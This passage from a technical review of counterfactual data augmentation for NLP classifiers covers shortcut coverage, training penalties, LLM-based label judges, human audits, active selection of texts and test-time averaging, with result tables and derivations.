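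Recent measurements say surprisingly little about whether language models' edits cover more label-relevant features than human ones. Bae and colleagues counted new words that edits introduced into the film reviews, and compared the counts with out-of-distribution accuracy after ordinary training:

| Edits | New words | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,392 | 88.9 |
| CORE | 498 | 89.9 |
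| GPT, simple prompt | 1,490 | 89.6 |

CORE's edits introduced by far the fewest new words but gave the highest accuracy. The number of new words is therefore a poor measure of useful variety, since an editor can use hundreds of new adjectives without ever changing a number, a comparison or a "but".

Edits written by language models still seem to be repetitive. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, asked three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to edit texts in six languages so that a classifier would change its prediction. The models often just inserted a negation, especially in languages like English and German where one short word is enough. They also changed similar words in English, German and Spanish, so generating edits in several European languages may add less variety than hoped. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger and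 may be less repetitive. No one has yet repeated Joshi and He's test with a current model, which would mean sorting its edits by kind and checking how well training on each kind transfers to the others.

### Training constraints that keep unedited features in use

The other remedy leaves the edits as they are and changes the training. Fan and colleagues add two penalties to the classification loss $L_P$:

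$$L = L_P + \alpha L_{IRM} + \beta L_{OCD}$$

The first, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), treats originals and edits as two environments and measures whether scaling all of the classifier's outputs up or down would reduce the loss in each. The penalty is zero only if no such rescaling helps in either environment, which is meant to favour features that work in both. The second penalty splits the network's vector representation of a text into the part that affects the prediction and the part that doesn't. It penalises differences between an original and its edit in the part that doesn't, to encourage the network to represent their shared context in the same way.

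Fan and colleagues intend the first penalty to recover the label-relevant features that the edits leave unchanged. But in their own linear model, these features, like the shortcut, predict the right label in the original data and the wrong one in the edited data. Only the edited features predict the right label in both, so a penalty that favours invariant features should discard the unedited ones again. If the method helps, it is probably for some other reason.

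It helped in their experiments, though judging the gains requires a comparison with training on no edits. The table shows RoBERTa's average out-of-distribution accuracy. The automatic edits use a dictionary to replace sentiment words.

| Task and kind of edits | Originals only | With edits | With edits and both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, human edits | 90.3 | 91.6 | 93.0 |
| Sentiment, automatic edits | 90.3 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
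| NLI, human edits | 67.9 | 71.0 | 72.7 |

The largest gain from the penalties, 5.9 points, was for automatic edits that had lowered accuracy by almost 9 points, so accuracy would have been higher without those edits. With human edits, the gains were 1.4 and 1.7 points.

*PairCFR* tested the method again on human edits, with mixed results. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, RoBERTa gained 1.4 points on sentiment and 0.9 on NLI. BERT gained 2.1 on NLI and nothing on sentiment, and a smaller network based on DistilBERT lost 4.0 on NLI.

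*PairCFR* proposes a contrastive loss instead. For a text $i$, another text $p$ with the same label and all texts $n$ in the batch with a different label, it is the average over $p$ of

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ip}/\tau} + \sum_n e^{s_{in}/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity of two texts' vectors and $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The texts with a different label include $i$'s own edit, which the network can only separate from $i$ by the edited words. But they also include unrelated texts, which differ from $i$ in many ways, so the other label-relevant features become useful again. The argument doesn't exclude shortcuts, which can also help to separate unrelated texts, so the edits still have to keep those in check. The balance depends on the batch size. Accuracy rose at first as batches got larger, then levelled off or fell slightly,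 perhaps because the unrelated texts drowned out the edits.

The table shows average out-of-distribution accuracy. The third row is a contrastive method that uses paraphrases of the originals and no label-flipping edits.

| Training method | BERT, sentiment | BERT, NLI | RoBERTa, sentiment | RoBERTa, NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 85.4 | 52.4 | 87.1 | 64.7 |
| Originals and edits | 86.3 | 52.7 | 87.7 | 63.8 |
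| Originals and paraphrases, contrastive | 85.8 | 52.4 | 89.3 | 65.9 |
| Originals and edits, contrastive | 87.7 | 55.6 | 89.9 | 66.8 |

With the contrastive loss, RoBERTa's accuracy on NLI goes from slightly below that of training on the originals alone to about 2 points above it. But contrastive training without label-flipping edits achieves more than half of that gain, and most of the gain on sentiment. For BERT on NLI, the paraphrases add nothing and the whole 3-point improvement comes from the edits, which fits the idea that weaker models benefit more from edits.

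SALAD's contrastive loss likewise undid most of the harm its edits had caused on NLI. Accuracy on the hard MNLI sets was 74.5% with the full method and still 73.8% when Bae and colleagues replaced the blanked-out copies with copies that had random word changes, so most of the recovery does not depend on how the system makes the same-label copies.

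## Remaining shortcuts and wrongly labelled edits

Even if edits vary every label-relevant word, an automatic pipeline's edits may still miss some of the dataset's shortcuts, and its checker may accept edits whose label is now wrong. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses both faults in a model simple enough to solve by hand.

### How many shortcuts the edits must cover

Each text in the model has several shortcuts and one label-relevant feature, which Alavi calls the core. Every feature points to one of two equally common labels. It points to the correct one with a fixed probability $u$, independently of the other features given the label. The strength of a feature is its log-odds:

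$$s = \log\frac{u}{1-u}$$

The best logistic classifier adds up the strengths of the features that favour each label and picks the label with the larger total. Label-preserving edits cover a shortcut by giving it a random value, so the shortcut is right half the time and its strength is log 1 = 0.

The classifier does worst on texts where the core points to the correct label and every uncovered shortcut points to the wrong one. It gets these texts right only if

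$$s_{\text{core}} > \text{sum of } s \text{ over the uncovered shortcuts}$$

Suppose the core of a film review agrees with the label 90% of the time, and two shortcuts, the genre and the lead actor, each agree with it 85% of the time. The core's strength is log 9 = 2.20, and each shortcut's is 1.73.

| Shortcuts covered | Strength of the core | Strength of the uncovered shortcuts | Probability given to the correct label in the worst group |
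|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.20 | 3.47 | 22% |
| One | 2.20 | 1.73 | 61% |
| Both | 2.20 | 0 | 90% |

Covering one of the two shortcuts, genre and actor, is enough because the core feature outweighs the other. In-distribution accuracy falls from 95.2% to 90% because the two shortcuts together used to correct some of the errors from relying on the core feature alone. Covering the second shortcut does not lower accuracy further.

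The result depends on editing every training text. If half are left unedited, the covered shortcut still agrees with the label 67.5% of the time and keeps a strength of 0.73. Added to the uncovered shortcut's 1.73, this outweighs the core.

It also depends on balanced labels. If only 30% of the training reviews are positive, the classifier starts with log-odds of 0.85 against "positive". A positive review in the worst group then has total log-odds of 2.20 − 1.73 − 0.85 = −0.38, so the classifier labels it negative.

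### Covering one shortcut can hurt a group

When a text contains two shortcuts, one that points to the correct label can offset one that points to the wrong label. If the counterfactual data covers the helpful shortcut but not the misleading one, the classifier loses this offset and may mislabel the text. Image researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect.

No group changes from right to wrong in the example above, but one does in Alavi's example, where the core is right 80% of the time and three shortcuts agree with the label 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. The table shows the total strength in favour of the correct label, so a negative number means a wrong prediction.

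| Shortcuts covered | Only the 88% shortcut misleads | All three shortcuts mislead |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.74 | −3.96 |
| The 95% shortcut | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| The 95% and 88% shortcuts | +1.79 | +0.98 |

Suppose the 95% shortcut is genre and the 88% shortcut is the lead actor. A positive review of a romance mentions an actor who appears mostly in negative reviews. At first, the word "romance" helps to outweigh the actor's name. Once the edits have covered genre, the name leads the classifier to label the review negative. The classifier comes closer to the correct label on reviews in which all three shortcuts mislead, but it still gets them wrong.

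The rule for the worst group limits this damage, because no group fails once the core features outweigh all the uncovered shortcuts combined. Covering the strongest shortcuts first reaches that point with the least work.

A developer can find the strongest remaining shortcut by randomising each one in turn and measuring how far the classifier's log-odds move. Counting changed predictions is less reliable, because when several shortcuts agree, the others can keep the prediction the same after one is randomised. In an image experiment with eight shortcuts that agreed, counting changed predictions found none of them in three of five runs, while measuring log-odds found all eight in every run.

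### How many wrong labels the classifier can tolerate

A label-preserving edit can accidentally change the verdict of a review. If the checker accepts the edit and the review keeps its old label, the result is a false accept. Let $\delta$ be the share of false accepts among the accepted edits, and let $p$ be the probability that the core is right in the original data. In the edited data, the core then agrees with the label at the rate

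$$p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\delta$$

The worst group stays safe as long as this rate is higher than $q$, the probability that would correspond to the combined strength of the uncovered shortcuts. The largest tolerable share is therefore

$$\delta^{*} = \frac{p-q}{2p-1}$$

The checker can be less accurate when the edits cover more of the shortcuts. If they cover one of the two 85% shortcuts, $q$ is 0.85 and the tolerance is (0.90 − 0.85)/0.80 = 6.25%. If they cover both, no shortcut competes with the core, so $q$ is 0.5 and the tolerance is 50%.

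The 50% limit assumes unlimited data, though, so it is not a safe target. Just below 50%, the core barely predicts the label in the edited data, and a classifier trained on a few thousand texts could easily fail to learn the connection.

The tolerance for false accepts also shrinks when original texts stay in the training set. Alavi simulated a core feature that is right 95% of the time and five shortcuts, three of them covered by the edits. The worst group stayed safe with up to 24% false accepts when every training text was an edit, but only up to 6% when half were originals.

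### Why one wrong label can be enough

These tolerances assume noisy data, in which the core feature and the shortcuts sometimes predict the wrong label. Without that noise, a single false accept can ruin a classifier that fits every training example.

Suppose that every positive training review praises a romance and every negative one criticises a horror film. Let $w_c$ be the classifier's weight on the verdict and $w_s$ its weight on the genre. Positive verdicts and romances count as +1, negative verdicts and horror films as −1, and a positive total means "positive". Now an edit turns the praise in one review into criticism, and the checker accepts it with the label "positive". To fit this example, the classifier needs

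$$-w_c + w_s > 0$$

But a review that praises a horror film has the total $w_c - w_s$, which is now negative, so a classifier that fits the false accept must mislabel every such review.

Continued training makes this worse because it moves a linear classifier towards the weights that separate the labels by the widest margin. Here the narrowest margin is $w_s - |w_c|$, which is largest when the verdict has no weight. In Alavi's simulation, one false accept among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps, as soon as the classifier had fitted that example.

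A penalty on large weights helps because the classifier no longer has to fit every example. The classifier tolerated up to 5 false accepts in 1,000 with a moderate penalty, and up to 30 with one ten times stronger. A single genuine review praising a horror film would also restore some weight to the verdict.

Real datasets nearly always contain such exceptions. A neural network can also memorise the odd wording of one bad example without changing how it treats genre in general. The result is best read as a warning against training for so long that the classifier fits every edit.

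### Tests on images and on NLI

Alavi tests deep networks mainly on images, with one short test on NLI. In one image test, the network classifies birds as land birds or water birds, and the background and a watermark are shortcuts. Because the images are composites, the edits can replace either shortcut exactly.

Covering the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Covering the watermark instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. With both covered, worst-group accuracy was 98.2%, and in-distribution accuracy was 98.5%, slightly below the 98.9% under ordinary training. This pattern matches the model's predictions.

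The predicted tolerances did less well. With only the background covered, 5% false accepts reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, although the original predicted safe limit was 10%. Accounting for the unequal number of land and water birds lowers the predicted limit to 3%, which fits the result, but Alavi made this correction after seeing it. In another test, on cats and dogs, accuracy declined gradually with no clear threshold. The formula seems useful for understanding what makes a classifier fragile, but not for deciding in advance how many errors to allow.

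Edits can also fail by changing too little. A generative image editor used in place of exact edits almost never damaged the bird, but most of its accepted edits left the type of background unchanged. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, about 19 points lower than with exact edits. Checking only for wrong labels would miss this problem.

For the NLI test, a 7-billion-parameter language model rewrote MNLI pairs in twelve ways that should keep the label, such as adding a negation, changing names or making the hypothesis longer. BERT then trained on these rewrites:

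| Training method | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 84.6 | 59.0 |
| All twelve kinds of rewrite, 4,000 further steps | 84.6 | 59.4 |
| All twelve kinds of rewrite, 12,000 further steps | 84.5 | 64.7 |
| Kinds chosen from the classifier's mistakes, 12,000 further steps | 84.5 | 62.8 |

In-distribution accuracy hardly changed. Using every kind of rewrite worked at least as well as trying to select the right ones, which supports covering many kinds. But some of the gain on HANS may come from longer training, since there was almost no gain after 4,000 steps. The rewrites also covered the word-overlap shortcut poorly. At most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites shared all their words with the premise without being entailed by it, and these are the pairs HANS tests.

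Another method in the same test learned to choose whichever rewrites changed the classifier's predictions most. In every run, it first chose longer hypotheses, the kind of rewrite with the most suspected label errors, and later added negations, which had the second most. An edit that changes the correct label should change the prediction, so a pipeline that selects edits for their effect on a classifier will tend to collect false accepts.

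### Language models as judges

The cheapest check is to ask a language model whether the label is correct. Ravuru and Srivastava compared six models on 1,350 NLI pairs that many people had labelled. Five scored between 79.5% and 81.6%, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 66.7%.

These scores overstate how well the judges can tell correct labels from wrong ones. The researchers asked about each pair three times, once for each possible label, so two of the three proposed labels were wrong, and a judge that rejected everything would score 66.7%. Qwen3-32B, the judge they chose, accepted 72.7% of the correct labels and 15.9% of the wrong ones. But these pairs come from a collection built around human disagreement, so ordinary edits should be easier to judge.

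The share of wrong labels that get through also depends on the generator. At the rates above, if 10% of the raw edits are wrongly labelled, about 2% of the accepted edits will be. If 40% are, as in the sample of CORE edits that Dixit and colleagues checked, about 13% of the accepted edits will be.

Several judges can do better than one, and Román Jaimes uses a panel of them. Suppose that three judges have Qwen3-32B's error rates and make their mistakes independently. The table shows what different voting rules would achieve:

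| Rule | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 73% | 16% |
| Two of three judges | 82% | 7% |
| All three judges | 38% | 0.4% |

A majority vote improves both figures. Unanimity removes nearly all wrong labels, but it also discards most of the good edits.

Real judges will help less than this, because their mistakes overlap. Language models learn from similar text, and an ambiguous sentence is ambiguous for all of them. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore chose their generator and judge from different model families, which also makes the judge less likely to favour the generator's style.

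Overlap is most harmful when the judges share the classifier's shortcut, and adding more judges with the same bias doesn't help. As with iFlip's acceptance rule, such judges may approve wrong labels that match the shortcut and reject the correct edits that are most useful for training.

*Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* avoids part of the problem.

This 2024 paper uses only edits meant to keep the label in its contrast sets, because label flips are harder to validate without human annotators. But the NLI rewrites above were also meant to keep the label, and some evidently changed it.

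### Human audits

Few studies report having people check a sample of the edits that an automatic judge has accepted. In the audit by Ravuru and Srivastava, all five wrong labels among the 50 NLI pairs were borderline cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely", that a more lenient reader would have accepted. Alavi used a second classifier instead of people, and it rejected 8–12% of the NLI rewrites that change negation. The true rate of wrong labels may be lower, because that classifier also makes mistakes. Some texts may have no single correct label. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) had people label 45 machine-written edits from each of three datasets and let them report when more than one label applied.

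Small audits also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a reviewer finds no wrong labels among 50 edits, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% (at 95% confidence). With one wrong label the upper limit is 9.1%, and with five it is about 20%. In the film-review example, where the tolerance is 6.25%, an audit of 50 edits would have to find no wrong labels to show that the true rate is within the tolerance.

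Even so, an audit of this size can catch a consistently bad kind of edit. In the bird test, Alavi included an edit that swapped in the wrong kind of bird but kept the label. A simulated checker accepted a tenth of these swaps. The audit found that 50 out of 50 were wrong and removed them. Without the audit, worst-group accuracy fell from 98.2% to 85.6%.

An audit can also help to estimate how well the finished classifier handles edited texts. The classifier can be wrong on a correctly edited text only if it was wrong on the original or changed its prediction. Leaving out the allowances for sampling error, this gives

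$$\text{error on edits} \le \text{error on originals} + \frac{\text{share of predictions that change}}{1 - \text{highest plausible share of wrong labels}}$$

If a classifier is wrong on 8% of the originals and changes its prediction on 5% of the accepted edits, and up to 10% of those edits may be wrongly labelled according to the audit, the limit is 8% + 5%/0.9 = 13.6%. The limit doesn't cover shortcuts that the edits don't vary. It can also fail if the checker tends to reject correct edits that would have changed the prediction, as a judge that relies on the same shortcut might.

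### Learning to label the edits

In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) train a second classifier to label the edited texts, rather than assuming a label and then checking it. This pairwise classifier sees the original text, its label and the edited text, so it can focus on how the edit affects the label. For example, changing "This movie is great" to "This movie is supposed to be great" keeps the positive word but makes the sentiment negative.

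For sentiment, the method works as follows:

1. Polyjuice edits sentences from SST-2 in eight ways, such as negation, insertion and deletion.
2. People label 100 of the edits, and the pairwise classifier trains on them. In the stronger version, it also sees what the original sentiment classifier predicts for both texts.
3. The pairwise classifier labels about 900 more edits.
4. The sentiment classifier, a RoBERTa network, trains on all 1,000.

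In the full method, the generator also favours edits whose labels the pairwise classifier is unsure about. The table shows accuracy on reviews and tweets from outside SST-2:

| How the edits get their labels | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 90.8 | 84.3 | 80.0 | 84.8 |
| Original label, reversed for negations | 88.7 | 84.1 | 78.5 | 84.6 |
| Sentiment classifier's own prediction | 90.7 | 84.2 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
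| Pairwise classifier | 92.0 | 85.7 | 81.9 | 85.8 |
| Pairwise classifier with both predictions | 92.8 | 86.9 | 82.8 | 86.4 |
| Full method | 92.8 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 88.1 |

Every row except the first uses the same number of edits, so the differences between those rows are good evidence that the labels matter. Edits with assumed labels lowered accuracy on all four test sets, while edits with learned labels raised it. Labels from the sentiment classifier itself didn't help, presumably because they repeat its mistakes. All the methods performed about equally well on ordinary SST-2 sentences.

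The pairwise classifier could also label kinds of edit it had never seen. When Balashankar and colleagues left edits to quantifiers (words like "all" and "some") out of its training, the sentiment classifier's error rate on such edits stayed at 1.8%. When they left these edits out of the sentiment classifier's training too, the error rate rose to 13.0%. A few human labels can therefore be enough to label many more edits, but the sentiment classifier's training edits still have to include each kind of change.

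The study did not measure how often the learned labels were correct, and the researchers acknowledge the risk that labels drift away from what people would choose. Some of the data is also questionable. In one example, "A dog is embraced by the dog" is labelled positive and its negation negative, though neither expresses an opinion about a film. Higher accuracy on other datasets shows that the labels were useful overall, but a developer who needs to know what share are wrong still needs people to check a sample.

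## Mixing edited and original examples in training

A developer with a set of checked edits must decide how to train on them. The edits can replace originals or be added to them, and they can make up a small or large share of the training set. The developer can include them from the start or use them only for fine-tuning, which is further training of a classifier that has already learned the task. The loss can treat an original and its edit as separate examples or compare them directly.

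### How many edits for each original

Label-flipping edits on their own contain the shortcut in reverse, so they need originals beside them. The linear model with one label-relevant feature and one shortcut shows how the proportion matters. If ideal edits make up a share $m$ of the training set, the average of $x_s y$ falls from 1 to $c = 1 - 2m$, and so does the average of $x_r x_s$. The least-squares weights become

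$$w_r = \frac{2-c^2}{4-c^2}, \qquad w_s = \frac{c}{4-c^2}$$

| Share of edits | Weight on content | Weight on shortcut | Accuracy in distribution | Accuracy, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 92.1 | 50.0 |
| 8% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 91.7 | 61.6 |
| 25% | 0.47 | 0.13 | 89.2 | 75.4 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 75% | 0.47 | −0.13 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| 100% | 0.33 | −0.33 | 50.0 | 92.1 |

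Equal numbers of original and edited examples cancel the shortcut exactly. The 8% row matches the training set of Kaushik and colleagues, who added 1,707 edited examples to 19,000 originals and saw no loss of in-distribution accuracy. At that share, the shortcut keeps about three quarters of its weight in the linear model, so accuracy may have held partly because the classifier's reliance on the shortcut had not fallen much.

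Equal numbers of edited and original examples are not always best, because real edits are narrower than ideal ones. Joshi and He found that narrow edits did little harm when they made up only 10% of a larger training set.

When the original dataset is large, it is hard to make edited examples a substantial share of the training data. SNLI has about 550,000 training pairs, so even 15,000 edits would make up less than 3% of the combined set. A developer who wants a higher share has to make far more edits, discard most of the originals or train in two stages.

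### Fine-tuning on edits and fresh originals

Román Jaimes chose two stages. He first trained ELECTRA-Small on all of SNLI in the ordinary way. He then built a set of edits in which the premise changes and the hypothesis stays fixed:

1. The program samples training pairs that contain one of the 20 phrases with the highest LF-LMI scores, such as "nobody is".
2. GPT-5-mini changes as few words of the premise as possible to give the pair a new label. Entailment becomes contradiction and contradiction becomes entailment. Half of the neutral pairs become entailments and the other half contradictions.
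3. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judge whether the edit is small, natural and correctly labelled. The program keeps it only if both accept it.

In one pair, the hypothesis is "The boys are outside", and the editor changed the premise so that two boys on a trampoline are inside. In another, the hypothesis "A tall human standing" was neutral until the editor added "tall" to a premise about a man standing in front of a class. Each edited example is kept with its original, so a phrase in the hypothesis appears equally often under two labels. In the validation pairs made this way, the share of occurrences of "nobody is" labeled contradiction fell from 100% to 50%.

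The checks have two weaknesses. GPT-5-mini judges its own edits, so it may repeat a mistake it made while editing. The judges must also assume that anything the premise doesn't mention is absent from the scene. Under that rule, the premise "A man stands on a street" contradicts the hypothesis "A man stands beside a dog", though many crowd workers would label the pair neutral.

The pipeline produced 14,631 edits. Fine-tuning lasted three epochs (passes through the training set), and each epoch combined these edits, their 14,631 originals and 29,262 ordinary SNLI pairs. The program drew a new sample of ordinary pairs for each epoch, so the classifier was trained on up to 88,000 of them in total. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, was a fiftieth of its value in the first stage.

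Román Jaimes compared this mixture with fine-tuning only on the edits and their originals. The consistency test has 468 pairs of original and edited examples.

| Training | SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on edited test | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuned without fresh originals | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Fine-tuned with fresh originals | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

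Adding new original examples reduced the loss in in-distribution accuracy from 5.3 points to 1.0 without reducing consistency. The classifier still gets exactly one text right in about 19% of the test pairs, down from 36%.

Román Jaimes attributes the larger loss of accuracy to catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same parameters for all texts, but fine-tuning adjusts them to fit only the texts in the current training set. Training does nothing to prevent worse predictions on other texts, because those errors don't raise the training loss. Adding fresh original examples to the training set includes such texts in the loss again.

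Giving up a shortcut that works on ordinary SNLI pairs can hardly account for most of the classifier's 5.3-point loss in accuracy, since training on the mixture produced the same consistency with only a fifth of that loss.

The label proportions probably contributed, however. No edit changes a pair's label to neutral, so neutral pairs make up only a sixth of the edits and their originals, compared with a third of SNLI. A classifier fitted to those proportions multiplies the odds of neutral against either other label by 0.4. For a pair it would otherwise split evenly between neutral and contradiction, the probability of neutral falls from 50% to 29%. Mixing in ordinary pairs raises the factor to two thirds and the probability to 40%. Fine-tuning on an edited set with balanced labels would show how much of the loss is due to forgetting.

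Without fresh original examples, SNLI accuracy fell steadily as the fine-tuning set grew to 29,000 texts, but it stayed near 88.4% when they were mixed in. Consistency rose in almost the same way under both methods and levelled off at about 81%.

These results are good evidence that fresh originals protect in-distribution accuracy. They are weaker evidence of better inference, because the same pipeline made both the training and test edits, and Román Jaimes did not test on another dataset. He also tried only one ratio, so it is unclear whether fewer fresh originals would have been enough.

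### Losses that compare the two texts

Ordinary training shuffles the data, so an original and its edited version usually end up in different batches and the loss never compares them. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel, 2020) argues that this discards useful information, because the difference between the two texts shows which change should alter the prediction.

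Their method, gradient supervision, works on the vectors that represent the texts. Let $x_i$ be a negative text, $x_j$ its positive edit and $f$ the classifier's score for "positive". The gradient $g$ of $f$ at $x_i$ is the direction in which a small change raises the score fastest. The penalty is

$$L_{GS} = 1 - \frac{g \cdot (x_j - x_i)}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert x_j - x_i\rVert}$$

The penalty $L_{GS}$ is zero when the gradient points from the original example straight towards the edited one. Training minimises the usual loss plus $\lambda L_{GS}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

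In the linear model, the gradient is the pair of weights $(w_r, w_s)$, and an ideal edit moves a negative example by $(2, 0)$. The penalty is 0.29 when the content and shortcut weights are equal, and zero when the shortcut weight is zero. The direction is the same for every pair, so the penalty works against the shortcut even if the numbers of originals and edits differ.

Gradient supervision may worsen the problem of narrow edits, because its penalty is smallest when the features an edit leaves unchanged have no weight, even if some of them are relevant to the label. It also assumes that the original and edited texts are close enough for the classifier to be approximately linear between them, and it adds two backward passes to each training step.

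Teney and colleagues report better out-of-distribution results on sentiment, NLI and two image tasks. In one image task, the classifier answers questions about pictures, and the link between a question's first words and its answer differs between training and test data. On this task, adding the penalty to training that already included edited examples raised test accuracy from 46.0% to 46.8% but lowered validation accuracy from 63.3% to 62.4%. These small changes are not a clear improvement overall.

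For label-preserving edits, the natural pairwise loss is a consistency penalty, which grows with the difference between the two predictions:

$$L_{C} = \left(f(x) - f(x')\right)^2$$

Here $x'$ is the text with a different context. In the linear model, an edit that reverses the shortcut changes the score by $2w_s$, so the penalty is $4w_s^2$. It shrinks the shortcut's weight and leaves the other weight alone. Adding it with strength $\lambda$ to least squares on the original data gives

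$$w_s = \frac{1}{3+8\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the weight falls from 0.33 to 0.09, though the edited texts never enter the classification loss. A stronger penalty brings the weight as close to zero as the developer wants.

The penalty has to be used with the ordinary loss, since a classifier that gives every text the same score has zero penalty. It depends on the edit preserving the original text's label, even though it doesn't use the edited text's label. If the editor accidentally turns praise into criticism, the penalty trains the classifier to ignore the difference between them.

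### Choosing which texts to edit

When people write the edits, it matters which originals they receive. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Active Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, combined editing with active learning, in which the classifier helps to choose the texts that people label next. Their method, CounterAL, asks an annotator to label each chosen text and then to write a label-flipping edit. It works in rounds:

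1. For every unlabelled text, the program looks at the predictions of the classifiers from earlier rounds and calculates how much each label's probability varied. The highest variance is the text's score. (The choice in the first round is random.)
2. It groups the highest-scoring texts by similarity and takes one from each group, to avoid near-duplicates.
3. Annotators label and edit these texts.
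4. The classifier trains on the pairs. A special form of dropout sets to zero every feature on which an original and its edit barely differ, so only the differences remain.

A text whose predicted label changes is probably close to the boundary between two labels, where a small edit can flip the label. Deng and colleagues expect such close pairs of original and edited texts to be the most informative.

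The CounterAL experiments used RoBERTa on the human-edited film reviews and SNLI pairs, and on ANLI, a deliberately difficult NLI dataset. Existing human edits were used in place of live annotators. Every method received the same number of texts per round, including edits, so the comparison is size-matched. In the table, "ID" is in-distribution accuracy and "OOD" is out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on tweets for models trained on film reviews, on ANLI for those trained on SNLI, and on SNLI for those trained on ANLI.

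| Selection method | Reviews, ID | Reviews, OOD | SNLI, ID | SNLI, OOD | ANLI, ID | ANLI, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 92.2 | 82.8 | 76.3 | 36.7 | 39.9 | 33.1 |
| Least certain predictions | 93.3 | 72.9 | 77.3 | 38.9 | 42.0 | 34.6 |
| BADGE (uncertain and varied) | 93.1 | 66.8 | 77.2 | 38.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| CounterAL | 91.9 | 86.2 | 78.9 | 45.0 | 52.4 | 51.3 |

CounterAL did best on all three out-of-distribution tests. Its in-distribution accuracy fell by up to 1.4 points on film reviews but rose on both NLI datasets. Choosing the texts the classifier was least certain about, without editing them, raised in-distribution accuracy on reviews by one point and lowered accuracy on tweets by 10 points, so active learning alone can make a classifier more dependent on the source of its original training data.

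The choice of texts contributed more to out-of-distribution accuracy than the dropout did. When Deng and colleagues replaced their selection rule with BADGE but kept the edits and the dropout, out-of-distribution accuracy fell by 2.7 points for SNLI and 10.4 for ANLI. Removing the dropout instead lowered it by 1.2 and 2.9 points. These changes all moved in-distribution accuracy by less than a point. The dropout also removes label-relevant features that the editor did not change, which may limit its benefit.

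A separate test on ANLI shows a sharper trade-off. With 300 pairs chosen for high variance, accuracy was 45.1% in distribution and 50.6% out of distribution. With 300 pairs chosen for low variance, it was 47.2% and 34.6%. A developer who looked only at in-distribution accuracy would choose the low-variance pairs, which did 16 points worse out of distribution.

Annotators in a small study took 54 seconds to label a tweet and 48 seconds to write an edit. Tweets are short, however, and editing one of the longer film reviews took about five minutes.

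### Editing at prediction time

All of these methods change the classifier. Matton and colleagues leave it as it is and edit the text that it has to classify. An editor produces one version of the text for each value of the shortcut, the trained model classifies every version, and the final prediction is a weighted average:

$$\hat p(x) = \sum_s w_s(x)\, M(x_s)$$

Here $x_s$ is the text with shortcut value $s$, $M$ is the model's predicted probability, and the weights add up to 1. The shortcut value in the incoming text no longer matters, because the model scores the text with every value.

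In the earlier biography example, the job description favours "attorney" by 4 to 1, so the correct probability is 80%. The model trained on the 95% gender shortcut gives "attorney" a probability of 98.7% when the biography has the gender associated with attorneys and 17.4% when it has the other. The unweighted average of the two is 58%. Matton and colleagues prove that averaging with equal weights still ranks texts in the right order if the edits are perfect and the model has fitted its training distribution.

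The correct weights are the probabilities of each gender in the training data given the job description. In the example these are 77% and 23%, which gives 0.77 × 98.7% + 0.23 × 17.4% = 80%. The method can estimate the weights without the training data by using the probability that the language model assigns to each version of the text. This works only if the model has learned how common such texts were in training.

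The Select-CTTA procedure uses unlabelled test texts to choose between estimated and equal weights. It uses the estimated weights if changing the shortcut noticeably shifts predictions, the weights aren't concentrated on one value, and they vary with the content as the theory predicts. Otherwise it uses equal weights.

The tests covered six open models from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families. In addition to the biographies task, the models judged whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. The shortcut in the mathematics task is a closing remark such as "I think this solution is incorrect", which accompanied 95% of the incorrect solutions in training. Simple rules can swap this remark exactly, while Claude Opus edited the gender in the biographies.

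The table gives the average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. In the "matched" test the shortcut predicts the label as it did in training, and in the "reversed" test it predicts the wrong label. Fine-tuning covered either the label alone or the whole text and the label.

| Fine-tuned on | Method | Biographies, matched | Biographies, reversed | Mathematics, matched | Mathematics, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
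| Label | Ordinary prediction | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Label | Select-CTTA | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Label | Balanced training data | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Text and label | Ordinary prediction | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Text and label | Select-CTTA | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Text and label | Balanced training data | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

On the biographies, averaging does nearly as well as fine-tuning on balanced data. Both methods lose a few hundredths of AUROC on the matched test, and far more in mathematics, because the shortcut was useful there. In mathematics, models fine-tuned on text and label do slightly better with averaging than with balanced training. Matton and colleagues suggest that the estimated weights contain extra information about the label.

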